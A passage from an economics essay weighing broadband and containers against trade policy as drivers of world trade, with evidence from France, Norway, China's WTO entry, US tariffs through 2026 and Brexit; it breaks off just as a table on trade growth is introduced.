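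The final version of the study, Malgouyres, Mayer and Mazet-Sonilhac's *Technology-Induced Trade Shocks?* (2021), estimated that broadband also reduced consumer prices by 2.22 percent, and that better access to foreign goods accounted for about a third of the reduction. This figure is less certain than the rise in imports because it depends on a model of how firms choose their suppliers and set prices.

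### Norway and the "death of distance"

A similar study of Norway found no clear increase in trade. Akerman, Leuven and Mogstad (2018), in *Information Frictions, Internet and the Relationship between Distance and Trade*, examined exports and imports between 420 Norwegian municipalities and 181 countries from 2001 to 2008. Norway too had connected its municipalities in stages, as public money and difficult terrain allowed. Going from no broadband coverage to full coverage raised trade by an estimated 5 percent on average, but this was not statistically significant, with a range of uncertainty from a 14 percent fall to a 29 percent rise.

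The Norwegian result doesn't contradict the French one. Norway has far fewer municipalities, which makes an effect harder to detect. The Norwegian study also left out any year in which a municipality and a country did not trade with each other. If a town's firms used broadband to start buying from a new country, this would not appear as growth in the estimate. In France, new source countries were an important part of the effect.

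Akerman and colleagues found that broadband shifted Norwegian firms' trade toward nearer and larger countries. This contradicts the "death of distance" that some writers predicted in the 1990s, when they expected modern communications to make location largely irrelevant. The estimates imply that without broadband, a municipality would trade about 43 percent as much with one country as with another of the same size half as far away. If all its firms used broadband, this would fall to about 38 percent.

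Their explanation is that a buyer who knows of only one foreign supplier will pay a high freight charge, while a buyer who can find ten online will choose one whose goods are cheap to ship. Better information so makes the remaining trade costs matter more. In line with this, the effect was stronger for goods that differ from maker to maker, such as machinery, than for standard goods with a public price.

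This could also make trade policy matter more. If buyers can easily find another supplier when freight is expensive, they can presumably do the same when a tariff raises the price of one country's goods. Akerman and colleagues did not test this, but their model predicts that trade responds more strongly to trade costs in general.

### Submarine cables and jobs in Africa

Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, studied jobs rather than trade. Submarine cables from Europe brought faster internet to African coastal cities at different times. Hjort and Poulsen compared people and firms in places on the overland cable network with those in places off it, before and after the submarine cables arrived, as they explained in an article for the Cato Institute. Using data from 12 countries, they found large increases in employment, mainly in skilled occupations,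 with little sign that jobs had moved from elsewhere. In the countries with data on firms, exports also rose and seemed to be one reason for the new jobs.

This evidence is now much weaker than it first appeared. Roodman (2024) reworked the analysis in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* and found that most of the results did not hold up. They changed when he located the survey respondents by another method. The study also used night-time light seen from space as a sign of economic activity, but the satellite was replaced at the end of 2009, just as many of the cables were arriving. Hjort and Poulsen counted only places very close to a cable as connected, but most of their data were too coarse to identify those places, and Roodman saw no clear technical reason for the cutoff.

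Fast internet may still have created jobs and exports in Africa. But the French study is much better evidence that broadband increases trade, and France is a rich country that already had good roads, ports and telephone lines.

### What broadband did for services

Broadband should matter most for services, since it can deliver them as well as help sell them. Mayer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Richard Kneller and Jonathan Timmis that found that broadband increased exports of services. Researchers have studied trade in services less than trade in goods, partly because services leave no customs record when they cross a border.

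Digitally delivered services made up 55 percent of all trade in services in 2025, according to the WTO's *Services bodies discuss digital payments, LDC participation and trade trends* (2026). Total trade in services grew 12 percent year on year in the first quarter of 2026 and 10 percent in the second.

The 55 percent describes how the services reached the customer, not how much trade broadband created. Some of these services would have crossed borders without broadband, since banks and insurers had long dealt with foreign customers by telephone and telex. Some of the growth also replaced trade in goods. A film on a disc counts as a good when it crosses a border, but a streamed film usually counts as a service, so switching to streaming raises services trade and lowers goods trade even if people watch no more foreign films than before.

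Froman's claim about services is thus plausible, and the timing fits better than it would for goods. But nobody has measured how much each cause contributed to the growth of services trade, as Baier and Bergstrand did for goods, so the evidence doesn't establish that broadband did "a lot more" than trade policy.

### Agreements, competition rules and subsidies

Broadband also depended on government decisions, including some on trade policy. In December 1996, 29 governments concluded the Information Technology Agreement at a WTO conference in Singapore. They promised to abolish tariffs on computers, semiconductors, telecommunications equipment and similar goods, mostly by 2000. The agreement made network equipment cheaper, though rapid technical progress probably cut prices more.

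In February 1997, 69 governments made commitments at the WTO on opening their telecommunications markets. Many countries still had a single telephone company, often owned by the state. Most of the 69 also accepted common rules for regulating these companies. A dominant company had to connect its competitors' networks to its own on fair terms, and the regulator had to be independent of it.

Uncertainty about competition rules could also slow investment. In the early 2000s France Télécom hesitated to upgrade exchanges outside the largest cities because it did not know whether it could make a profit when competitors used them. A series of decisions by the French regulator resolved this uncertainty. The company also ran into a debt crisis, and the government bailed it out in 2002 and increased its stake.

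The broadband rollout then sped up. Under government pressure, France Télécom promised in 2003 to reach 90 percent of the population by the end of 2005, at a cost of 600 million euros. From 2004, local governments subsidized connections and encouraged competing providers. By July 2007, the company reported that it had covered 98 percent of mainland France's population.

Norway's government played an even larger part. It wanted broadband in every area at a uniform price and channeled most of its investment through Telenor, the state-owned telephone company. Local governments had to provide broadband to schools, hospitals and public offices by 2005. A separate fund spent 400 million kroner on nearly 400 local projects between 1999 and 2005.

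Both countries would have had broadband without these programs, at least in the big cities, where it was profitable. Public policy mainly affected how soon smaller places got it. In France, the effect on imports grew fairly steadily to 25 percent over five years. A town that waited another year would therefore have imported roughly 5 percent less in the meantime.

In France and Norway, economists could measure broadband's effect only because it reached different places at different times. Public decisions and funding partly determined that timing, which complicates the contrast between broadband and policy.

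### Filtering, data localization and licenses

Governments can still decide which services cross the border once a network exists. China is the clearest example. It uses much the same internet technology as other countries but filters foreign content, blocking Google's search engine, Facebook, YouTube and many foreign news sites. The US Trade Representative listed this filtering among China's trade barriers in 2016. The filtering has reduced foreign competition for Chinese companies such as Baidu and Tencent at home, although they might have won many of the same customers anyway.

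Chinese factories have used the internet to sell goods despite the government's filtering. After French firms got broadband, their purchases from China rose at least as much as their purchases from other countries. Broadband made trade in both goods and online services easier, but China's government allowed the goods exports while keeping out foreign online services.

*Data localization* laws require companies to store certain data inside the country. Russia has required this for its citizens' personal data since 2015. China's Cybersecurity Law has required it since 2017 for personal and other important data that operators of critical infrastructure collect in the country. Governments usually justify such laws on grounds of privacy, security or law enforcement, but the laws also raise trade costs. A company that could otherwise handle payrolls for ten countries from one data center may need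 one in each, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one.

Licensing rules restrict even services that need no special treatment of data. Accountants, architects and doctors usually need a license for each country in which they practice. An audit sent over broadband may have no legal force if the accountant lacks a local license. Many developing countries have also promised relatively little market access for services supplied from abroad.

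These barriers are hard to compare with tariffs because no one pays duty or freight on a blocked service. WTO members were still discussing such barriers in late 2026, including concerns about cybersecurity measures in China and Vietnam and Indian measures affecting mobile apps.

### The end of the moratorium on digital customs duties

In May 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions", such as downloaded software, and this moratorium was in place for most of the period. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose 2026) traces its history. The moratorium was a political promise that members had to renew about every two years and could not enforce through the WTO's dispute procedures.

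WTO members never agreed on what the moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions covered. The main interpretations differ on whether it includes a film downloaded from abroad or a service such as online accounting.

| Interpretation | Does it forbid a duty on the film? | Does it forbid a duty on the accounting service? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the signal that carries the content | No | No |
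| Products that once came in physical form | Yes | No |
| The signal and everything it carries | Yes | Yes |

The moratorium on digital customs duties cost governments little in 1998, when people bought few products online. As digital trade grew, India, Indonesia, South Africa and others became more critical of it. A country with a 10 percent duty on books collects $2 on an imported $20 printed book and nothing on the same book as a download. Poorer countries tend to rely more on customs revenue, and some also wanted duties to protect new digital companies from large foreign competitors. Supporters replied that duties would raise costs for local firms that use foreign software, and that a tax on all digital sales, domestic or foreign, would raise money more efficiently.

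The moratorium expired in March 2026, when the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended without agreement on an extension. The United States had first wanted to make it permanent, then proposed extending it until the end of 2030. Brazil and Turkey wanted a two-year extension. In its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the USTR blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking a text that 164 members supported. Anonymous participants from Africa, South America and Asia told Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, that American negotiating strategy deserved much of the blame.

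According to Jose, the moratorium had lapsed twice before 2026, after failed conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003, and members later restored it. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) nevertheless calls the 2026 expiry the first. The earlier lapses were side effects of disagreements on other subjects, whereas in 2026 members disagreed about the moratorium itself.

Smaller groups have since made their own promises. On 28 March, 67 members announced that they would put an Agreement on Electronic Commerce into effect among themselves. It bans these duties, and they expect the ban to be permanent. In another statement, 23 members promised that from 8 May they would not charge each other these duties. Both groups use the broadest interpretation. The United States has also obtained permanent promises from several countries in recent trade deals by threatening higher tariffs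 on their goods.

The agreement's 67 members have not been able to add it to the WTO's rules, which would require consensus. In July the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan questioned its legal status and its use of WTO staff, as the Trade β Blog reported in *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Pakistan said it did not object to the agreement's substance.

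Turkey announced in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension of the general moratorium, but the WTO's General Council met in October without reaching a decision. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* described the moratorium as still lapsed. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026), although the General Council could restore the moratorium sooner.

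The expiry may change little in the short term, because these duties are hard to collect. A customs office would have to determine what someone downloaded, what it was worth, which country it came from and when it entered. No WTO member charged such duties while the moratorium was in force. Indonesia came closest in 2018, when it created a tariff category for software and other digital goods, but it set the rate at zero. Jose thinks these difficulties probably did more than the moratorium to keep governments from charging duties.

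## China's entry into world trade and the language of inevitability, 1993 to 2016

Long before Froman wrote about a sense of inevitability, heads of government were telling voters that nobody could stop globalization. Some said this while asking for support for a trade agreement, even though there is little reason to fight over an agreement if trade will grow whatever governments do. China's entry into world trade offers a test of whether trade policy matters, because the United States changed one rule on Chinese goods while hardly changing the tariffs importers paid.

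### What Clinton and Blair said

In September 1993 President Clinton was starting a hard campaign to get NAFTA, the free trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, through Congress. In *Remarks at the Signing Ceremony for the Supplemental Agreements* (Clinton, 1993), he said Washington could not change the fact that factories and information can "flash across the world". He argued from the fall of communism in Eastern Europe that even a totally controlled society could not resist such change.

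In the same speech, Clinton also gave policy a good deal of credit. He said that the American decision after the Second World War to build a system of freer trade had done much to make the middle class prosperous. He also complained that Mexico required American carmakers to build in Mexico any cars they wanted to sell there. The carmakers would export only 1,000 cars to Mexico that year but expected to ship 60,000 in the first year of NAFTA. That forecast depended on a change in the law, not on new technology.

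When Clinton signed NAFTA into law in December 1993, he said "We cannot stop global change" (reprinted in Macmillan's *Sources for America's History*). Yet in the same remarks he attributed the coming growth in the world economy to a decision by the United States to "compete, not retreat" (Clinton, 1993).

Clinton's best-known statement came in November 2000, when he called globalization "the economic equivalent of a force of nature, like wind or water" in *Remarks at Vietnam National University in Hanoi, Vietnam* (Clinton, 2000). He said people can use wind to fill a sail and protect themselves from storms, but they cannot make the wind go away. He was speaking to students, five weeks after signing a law on trade with China, so he was not asking anyone for a vote. He also described how much Vietnam's own government had changed. It had disbanded collective farms, and the country had become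 the world's second-largest rice exporter. He told the students that only the Vietnamese could decide whether to keep opening their markets.

Tony Blair, the British prime minister, went further at his party's September 2005 conference. In *Tony Blair's speech in full*, Blair (2005) said that people who wanted to stop and debate globalization "might as well debate whether autumn should follow summer". He said that tariffs and subsidies no longer protected anyone, because the dam holding back the global economy had burst years earlier. Even so, he wanted governments to prepare people for competition through education and childcare, and he promised to press for more open markets at the world trade talks that December.

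Trade barriers still existed. The European Union had put new quotas on Chinese clothing that June, and tens of millions of garments were soon stuck at European ports. The EU and China settled the dispute in early September while Blair was in Beijing, three weeks before he compared globalization to the seasons.

Both leaders' claims are more convincing for one country than for all countries as a group. Britain could not have stopped China from building factories, and a British tariff would not have made British exporters more competitive in other markets. But the rich countries together decided how much of those factories' output could enter their markets.

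### Froman's case for the Trans-Pacific Partnership

As trade representative, Froman spoke about globalization much as Clinton had. In *A Values-Driven Trade Policy* (Froman 2014), delivered in February 2014, he pointed out that the capacity of the world's container fleets had grown by 50 percent in five years and that the number of internet users had doubled to 3 billion. He said the question was not whether Americans could roll back globalization but whether they would "shape it or be shaped by it". He was citing the container and the internet as reasons to negotiate trade agreements, whereas his 2026 article uses them to show how little trade policy mattered.

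Froman repeated this argument until he left office. In October 2015 he called globalization a force and trade agreements the way to shape it, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Road Ahead for TPP*. A year later, while Congress was still undecided, he added in *Who will write trade rules?* (Froman, 2016) that people are tempted to blame trade agreements because Congress cannot vote to stop automation or globalization.

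By shaping, Froman meant measures like those in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which he said would remove more than 18,000 tariffs on American exports (*Remarks by Ambassador Michael Froman to the Atlantic Council*, 2015). The agreement also had rules on labor, the environment, state-owned companies and the free flow of data. The alternative, he said, was a system with none of these protections. In his essay in Democracy Journal's *Getting Trade Right*, he objected that most of China's trade agreements had no labor or environmental rules and let countries force companies to hand over technology.

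Some of Froman's statements gave trade policy more than a shaping role. In the Atlantic Council speech, he credited trade liberalization since the Second World War with adding $13,000 a year to the average American household's income. In *The Strategic Logic of Trade*, Froman (2014) called the 1934 law that began the American program of negotiated tariff cuts a revolution in trade policy. These claims are hard to reconcile with the view that trade policy had little to do with globalization. But Froman was then trying to win support for an agreement, so he had a strong reason to make trade policy sound important.

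Congress never voted on the partnership, and President Trump withdrew the United States from it in January 2017. The other eleven countries put it into effect at the end of 2018 but suspended 22 of its provisions, many of them intellectual property rules that the United States had wanted.

### A change in the threat, not the tariff

China's case is a better test of trade policy because economists have measured what happened. The United States charged most countries low tariffs, which American law calls *normal trade relations* rates. Communist countries such as China faced the much higher rates of the 1930 Smoot-Hawley tariff act. From 1980 China paid the normal rates, but only under a waiver that had to be renewed every year. According to a research summary by the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, renewal was never certain because Congress often voted on the waiver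 and threatened to end it. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the House of Representatives voted three years in a row to revoke China's status, but the Senate did not agree.

In March 2000 Clinton asked Congress to make the normal tariff rates on Chinese goods permanent. He called the economic side of the deal a "one-way street" because China would cut many of its tariffs by half or more within five years, while the United States would only maintain the access that Chinese goods already had (Clinton 2000, *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*). His trade representative, Charlene Barshefsky, made the same point in a speech published by the news site Scoop. Clinton signed the law on 10 October (Clinton 2000, *Remarks on Signing Legislation on Permanent Normal Trade Relations With China*), and it took effect after China joined the WTO in December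 2001.

Clinton and Barshefsky were right about the tariffs, but removing the threat of higher ones can matter too. Suppose a Chinese firm must spend $100,000 on equipment and finding customers before it can sell in America. It would then earn $20,000 a year, and it could earn 10 percent a year by investing its money elsewhere. If the low tariff is certain to last, the future profits are worth $200,000 today, so the firm enters the market. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that the tariff will rise enough to end the business for good.

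value = 0.9 × (20,000 + value) ÷ 1.1

The 0.9 is the chance that the firm still has its business at the end of the year. If it does, it receives that year's profit and still owns the future profits, and dividing by 1.1 converts both into today's money. The value is $90,000, less than the cost of entry, so the firm stays out, although the tariff it would pay on its first shipment is the same. An American company deciding whether to close a factory at home and buy from China would make a similar calculation.

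### How much the threat had mattered

The size of the threatened tariff increase varied widely by industry. The gap between the normal tariff and the threatened one averaged about 33 percentage points, but it was about 23 points for an industry at the 25th percentile and 40 points for one at the 75th. Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, compared industries with large and small gaps before and after the law changed. Those with larger gaps lost more American jobs and had larger increases in imports from China. Moving from a 23-point to a 40-point gap meant a further loss of about 8 percent of an industry's jobs, relative to what would otherwise have happened.

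The gaps are useful for this comparison because they came mostly from the Smoot-Hawley rates, which nobody in 1930 had set with the Chinese factories of 2001 in mind. Pierce and Schott's result also held up when they adjusted for how much capital and skilled labor each industry used. This adjustment matters because the gaps might have been large for goods such as clothing, which need a lot of labor and which China would have sold more of anyway. An earlier version of the paper, *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (Pierce and Schott 2014), also compared the United States with the European Union, which did not change its policy toward China at that time, and found a different pattern of job losses there. If the cause had been only that Chinese factories were getting better at making certain goods, Europe should have had a similar pattern.

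*Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017) estimates that the reduced threat of a trade war can account for over a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. It also estimates that lower prices benefited American consumers as much as a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points would have. Both figures depend on the assumptions of a model of how firms decide to enter a market. An earlier version, *Policy Uncertainty, Trade and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2013), estimated that the reduced threat accounted for 22 to 30 percent of Chinese exports to the United States after accession. That is a share of all exports rather than of their growth, so the two estimates are not directly comparable.

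This is strong evidence that trade policy mattered, and it reveals a weakness in studies that measure policy by tariff rates. Baier and Bergstrand's method, for example, would have shown almost no change in American policy toward China in these years. But even by the higher estimate, other causes account for nearly two thirds of the growth in China's exports.

### China's own reforms

The most important of the other causes was probably China's domestic reforms. From 1978 the government allowed private business, let farmers sell part of their crops and opened special zones to foreign investors. In the late 1990s it closed or sold many state-owned companies. Much still remained to be reformed in March 2000, when Clinton said that only about a third of the economy was private enterprise and that state-owned companies still received 80 percent of business lending.

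In a 2012 study, Loren Brandt, Johannes Van Biesebroeck and Yifan Zhang estimated that Chinese manufacturing productivity rose by almost 8 percent a year between 1998 and 2007. At that rate, a factory would double its output from the same labor and equipment in about nine years. Some of the improvement came from Chinese trade policy. Mary Amiti and colleagues found that when China cut its own tariffs on parts and materials, its manufacturers became more productive and exported more.

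Chinese exports also grew rapidly to other rich countries, where the threat of tariffs had not changed. The American law cannot explain that growth, but better Chinese factories can. The law could still have mattered in the United States, because a more productive firm has more to gain from a reliable market. The reforms and the law probably reinforced each other, as cheaper freight and lower tariffs did in earlier decades.

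Some of the growth may also have been a late response to an earlier decision, the low tariffs that the United States first gave China in 1980. *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, a study by Alessandria, Choi and Ruhl of sixty years of trade between the two countries, describes a complete American embargo from 1950 to 1970. It also cites research that found the long-run response to trade liberalization to be more than three times the short-run response. Firms need time to find customers and build factories. If China's exporters were still adjusting to the 1980 tariffs in 2001, studies of the 2000 law could credit it with some of the growth that those tariffs caused. That growth would still be a result of American trade policy, but of the 1980 decision rather than the 2000 law.

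The embargo also shows how completely a government can block trade. Containerships were crossing the Pacific by the late 1960s, but they made no difference to trade between China and the United States.

Only some of China's reforms were trade policy, so comparing technology with trade agreements leaves out most of the reforms. China could hardly have achieved the same export growth without modern ports and telephones, but those had been available for years before the government opened the economy.

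### Who lost jobs, and how many

American manufacturing employment fell by 18 percent between March 2001 and March 2007. The best-known study of China's part in this is *The China Syndrome* (2013) by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson. They divided the mainland United States into 722 local labor markets and measured how exposed each was to Chinese imports. A town with many furniture workers was much more exposed than one with many aircraft workers.

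A simple comparison could mislead, because rising American demand for furniture, for example, could increase both imports and local jobs. To isolate the growth in imports that came from China's rising ability to export, Autor and his colleagues predicted American imports from the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries. For every additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. By their estimate, Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007. In a later study with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they included losses at suppliers and other local businesses, and estimated that 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs were lost between 1999 and 2011.

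Critics mostly accept that the exposed places suffered, but they question the national total of lost jobs. Comparisons between places, including those used to study containers and broadband, miss effects that the whole country shares, such as jobs created by cheaper parts or by workers moving to growing industries. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro built a model that includes these effects. They attributed to China about 550,000 of the manufacturing jobs lost between 2000 and 2007, or 16 percent of the decline, and found that the United States as a whole gained slightly. Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu found that growth in American exports to the world created enough jobs to offset most of the losses from Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007.

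Automation was also reducing factory employment. Fort, Pierce and Schott (2018), in *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, examined detailed records of American firms and factories and found support for both trade and technology as causes, but stressed that the contribution of each is difficult to estimate. A firm may buy machines because Chinese competitors have forced it to cut costs, in which case both explanations are correct.

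Even if the critics' figures are right, new jobs in one state do not help a 55-year-old furniture worker in another whose town lost its factory and who cannot sell the house or start again in a different trade. The studies agree far more about who was harmed than about how many jobs the country lost overall.

### Help for workers in the United States and Denmark

Clinton had promised this kind of help in his 1993 speech on NAFTA, when he said that the government owed workers a "reemployment system" whether they lost their jobs because of the agreement or for other reasons. The main American program for workers who lose jobs to imports, Trade Adjustment Assistance, dates from 1962. It paid for retraining and longer income support, but a group of workers first had to petition the Department of Labor and show that they had lost their jobs because of trade.

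The program reached few of the people affected. Autor and his colleagues found that in places where Chinese imports rose by $1,000 per worker, government payments to individuals rose by about $58 per adult. Only 23 cents of that was adjustment assistance, compared with more than $8 in disability benefits. Many people who lost factory jobs apparently left the workforce instead of retraining. In *Toward Globalization 2.0*, a report from a Washington technology-policy institute, Atkinson and Ezell (2025) accuse policymakers of voicing support for such workers and regions but doing little to help them.

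The program helped at least some of the workers who got in. Some government investigators approved many more petitions than others, so similar workers could get different decisions partly by luck. Benjamin Hyman (2018) used this variation to study the program and found that workers whose petitions succeeded earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years. Congress still let the program lapse, and it stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022.

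Denmark faced the same competition with a very different system. Danish employers can dismiss workers fairly easily, but in the 2000s low-paid workers could get up to 90 percent of their old wage in unemployment benefits, for as long as four years. The government also offered training and required the unemployed to look for work. According to OECD figures for the mid-2010s, Denmark spent about 2 percent of national output on training, job placement and similar programs, and the United States about 0.1 percent. Danish workers did not have to prove that they had lost their jobs to imports.

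Chinese competition still hurt Danish workers. Hâle Utar studied textile and clothing workers after the EU removed quotas on Chinese products in the 2000s, and found that those at exposed firms lost earnings for years compared with similar workers elsewhere. Many eventually moved into services. Nobody has directly tested how American workers would have done under the Danish system, and Denmark's small size and short commuting distances also give it advantages that no benefit program can copy.

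Denmark is a particularly useful case because its parliament had very little power over how many Chinese shirts arrived. The EU sets tariffs and quotas for all its members. But the Danish parliament could still decide how much of the cost fell on the people who used to make shirts. A government that cannot stop a change can still do a lot about how its effects are distributed, if it is willing to spend the money.

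### Garrett's middle position

The political scientist Geoffrey Garrett offered a way to combine the two explanations of globalization in *The Causes of Globalization* (2000). In his view, as technology improves, countries lose more by keeping their economies closed. Governments still choose whether to open them, but under growing pressure to do so.

Suppose a country bans imports of a product that costs 100 dollars at home and 70 dollars abroad. If freight is 25 dollars, an imported one would cost 95, so the ban costs buyers 5 dollars per unit. If freight falls to 5 dollars, the ban costs them 25 dollars per unit. On sales of a million units a year, their total cost rises from 5 million to 25 million dollars. A government that thinks protecting local producers is worth 10 million dollars a year will keep the ban until freight falls and then drop it, while one that thinks protection is worth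 30 million will keep it in both cases.

Garrett thought the pressure differed between parts of the economy. Computers and telecommunications had made it very difficult for governments to control money moving across borders. Governments could still restrict foreign companies' factories and trade in goods, but had increasingly decided not to. This account fits the history of the container and the telegraph better than one based on technology or policy alone. It can explain why so many governments opened their economies in the same few decades, and why some opened much later than others with access to the same ships.

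The pressure on a country to open its markets depends on other governments' policies as well as on technology. That pressure can leave little real choice, since a parliament's power to keep markets closed hardly matters if doing so would ruin the country. Froman's case for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, for example, depended heavily on what other governments would do. In 2016 he warned that China was negotiating its own agreement with 15 other countries, and that American companies might move abroad to get around foreign trade barriers. He also cited an estimate that a one-year delay would cost the United States $94 billion.

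These pressures came from trade barriers and agreements that other governments had chosen or were about to choose, not directly from ships or cables. Such pressure can seem inevitable to a single country, because its own vote will not make it go away, but the pressure would change if enough other countries voted differently.

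## Tariffs and trade disruption since 2018

Containers and broadband remained in use after 2018, but the United States began raising the tariffs it had spent decades cutting, and Britain left the European Union's single market. These years therefore show what trade policy can do when the technology of trade has not become worse. But a pandemic, several wars and a boom in AI investment also affected trade, so the effects of policy are hard to isolate.

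### American tariffs from 2018 to 2026

President Trump's first tariffs, in 2018 and 2019, covered steel, aluminum, washing machines, solar panels and about two thirds of imports from China. The economist Chad Bown calculated that the average American tariff on Chinese goods rose from about 3 percent to 21 percent, and that a partial deal in January 2020 lowered it only to 19 percent. President Biden kept most of these tariffs and raised a few, including the tariff on Chinese electric cars, which rose to 100 percent in 2024.

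The increases of 2025 were far larger. On 2 April Trump used a 1977 law on economic emergencies to announce tariffs on almost every country. According to Krugman's *The Trump Tariffs, Round IV* (2026), the announced rates would have raised the average American tariff to about 20 percent, roughly the level of the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930. That month the United States and China also raised their tariffs on each other above 100 percent, before a deal in May reduced them. In late October the two governments agreed to a one-year truce. The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by another 10 percentage points, and China suspended some new controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need.

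The Supreme Court ruled six to three on 20 February 2026 that the emergency law did not allow tariffs (Popli 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal*). Four days later the administration introduced a 10 percent tariff under a different law. That law allows such tariffs for only 150 days unless Congress extends them (Wiseman 2026, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*). When the 10 percent tariff expired in July, the administration replaced it with tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on about 60 economies, using a separate section of the same law that allows retaliation against unfair trade practices.

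In November USTR (2026) determined that 14 economies had excess industrial capacity that harmed American commerce, and proposed further tariffs. Almazora (2026) reports in *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* that China faces the steepest rates and that the duties could start in January 2027. York and Durante of the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, count more than 50 changes in American tariff policy since January 2025.

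The next table gives customs duties as a percentage of the value of all American imports.

| Period | Average tariff |
|---|---|
| 2017 | about 1.4% |
| 2019 | about 2.8% |
| 2024 | 2.4% |
| November 2025 | 10.5% |
| November 2026 | about 7% |

The figure for 2024 comes from the Tax Foundation, the one for November 2025 from Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effective Tariff Rates and Revenues (Updated February 3, 2026)* (2026), and the latest from Krugman. Other estimates for late 2026 are higher. Rainey's *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries* (2026) reports that the Tax Foundation estimates 12 percent and expects more than 14 percent if the proposed tariffs take effect.

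The estimates differ partly because the higher ones assume that Americans keep buying the same goods from the same countries. Suppose they buy 50 dollars of shirts from China at a tariff of 40 percent and 50 dollars from Vietnam at 10 percent. Duties then average 25 percent of the value of imports. If they respond to the tariffs by buying 20 dollars from China and 80 from Vietnam, the average falls to 16 percent, although neither tariff has changed. The average can therefore be low because tariffs have changed trade a great deal.

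Geoffrey Garrett argues that better technology makes closed markets more and more costly, which implies that Washington would come under pressure to reverse course. It did face some pressure. Krugman notes that Trump announced the latest round just after a heavy defeat in the midterm elections, and that exit polls showed the tariffs were very unpopular. So far the government has accepted the cost of restricting trade.

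### Trade between the United States and China

American imports from China fell by 29 percent in 2025, according to the WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026). China's share of American imports fell from 13.8 to 9.3 percent that year. It had been above 20 percent before the first tariffs in 2018. The WTO's economists estimate that trade between the two countries grew about 30 percent more slowly from 2018 to 2024 than their trade with the rest of the world.

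Chinese exports to the United States fell by about $105 billion in 2025, but exports to the rest of the world rose by $301 billion, with increases of 8.4 percent to the European Union, 13.4 percent to Southeast Asia and 25.8 percent to Africa. Goods diverted from the United States could explain at most about a third of that increase. The WTO also points to Chinese factories with spare capacity, which cut their prices to keep producing while demand at home was weak.

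American buyers also found other suppliers. Mexico overtook China as the largest source of American goods imports in 2023. Its trade agreement with the United States gave it an advantage, and in 2025 the administration exempted goods that met the agreement's rules from the emergency tariffs. In 2025 the United States also bought much more from Vietnam, Thailand, Taiwan, India and Indonesia. Many of these countries bought more from China that year, so some Chinese goods may have reached America through them.

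Such rerouting can increase recorded world trade. Suppose an American shop imports a 500 dollar phone from China. To avoid the tariff, the manufacturer moves final assembly to Vietnam, which imports 400 dollars of Chinese parts and adds 100 dollars of work. American imports from China fall by 500 dollars and imports from Vietnam rise by 500. Recorded exports worldwide rise from 500 to 900 dollars, although the shop still sells one phone and most of its value comes from China.

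To detect rerouting, economists trace where each part of a product's value was added. Such studies, cited by the WTO, found that indirect trade through third countries had grown by 2024 but replaced only a small share of the lost direct trade. The fall in trade between the two countries was therefore mostly real. The studies do not cover the much higher tariffs of 2025, which gave firms a stronger reason to reroute.

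The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 did not reduce world trade in the goods they targeted; that trade grew. Pablo Fajgelbaum and colleagues compared how countries outside the dispute changed their exports of taxed and untaxed products. On average, these countries sold more of the taxed products to both the United States and the rest of the world. One possible reason is that factories that expanded to serve American customers could then produce more cheaply for everyone.

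### Britain after Brexit

Britain's departure from the EU's single market and customs union in January 2021 is a test of non-tariff trade barriers, because the ports, trucks and broadband connections stayed the same. The new agreement kept tariffs at zero for goods mostly made in Britain or the EU, but exporters now had to complete customs forms, prove where their goods came from and, for many foods, pay for health certificates.

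Rebecca Freeman and colleagues studied the customs records of more than 100,000 British firms in *Deep Integration and Trade* (2024). They estimated that by 2022 Britain's new trading arrangements with the EU had reduced its goods exports to all countries by 6.4 percent and its imports by 3.1 percent. About one in seven of the firms that had exported to the EU stopped doing so. Small firms accounted for most of the decline, and the largest firms' exports hardly fell.

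The paperwork explains this pattern. If a certificate costs 200 pounds per shipment, it adds 20 percent to the cost of a 1,000 pound order but only 0.2 percent to a 100,000 pound order. The added paperwork does not show up in tariff rates, and neither did the end of the annual threat to Chinese exporters in 2000.

The estimate covers only goods trade in the first two years, so the final effect may be larger. Even so, trade with the EU did not collapse.

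### World trade kept growing

World trade as a whole did much better than forecasters expected. In April 2025 the WTO predicted that goods trade would shrink by 0.2 percent that year, according to Global Trade Review's *Trade growth likely to feel tariff hit in 2026* (2025). By October it was forecasting 2.4 percent growth, and its latest figure for the year is 4.2 percent. Its forecast for 2026 rose from 0.5 percent to 3.9 percent, according to the WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2025) and Reuters' *WTO upgrades goods trade forecast as AI boom offsets Middle East disruption* (2026).

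The table compares growth in trade and output, adjusted for price changes. The figures come from the WTO's March and October 2026 reports, and the last column compounds them.

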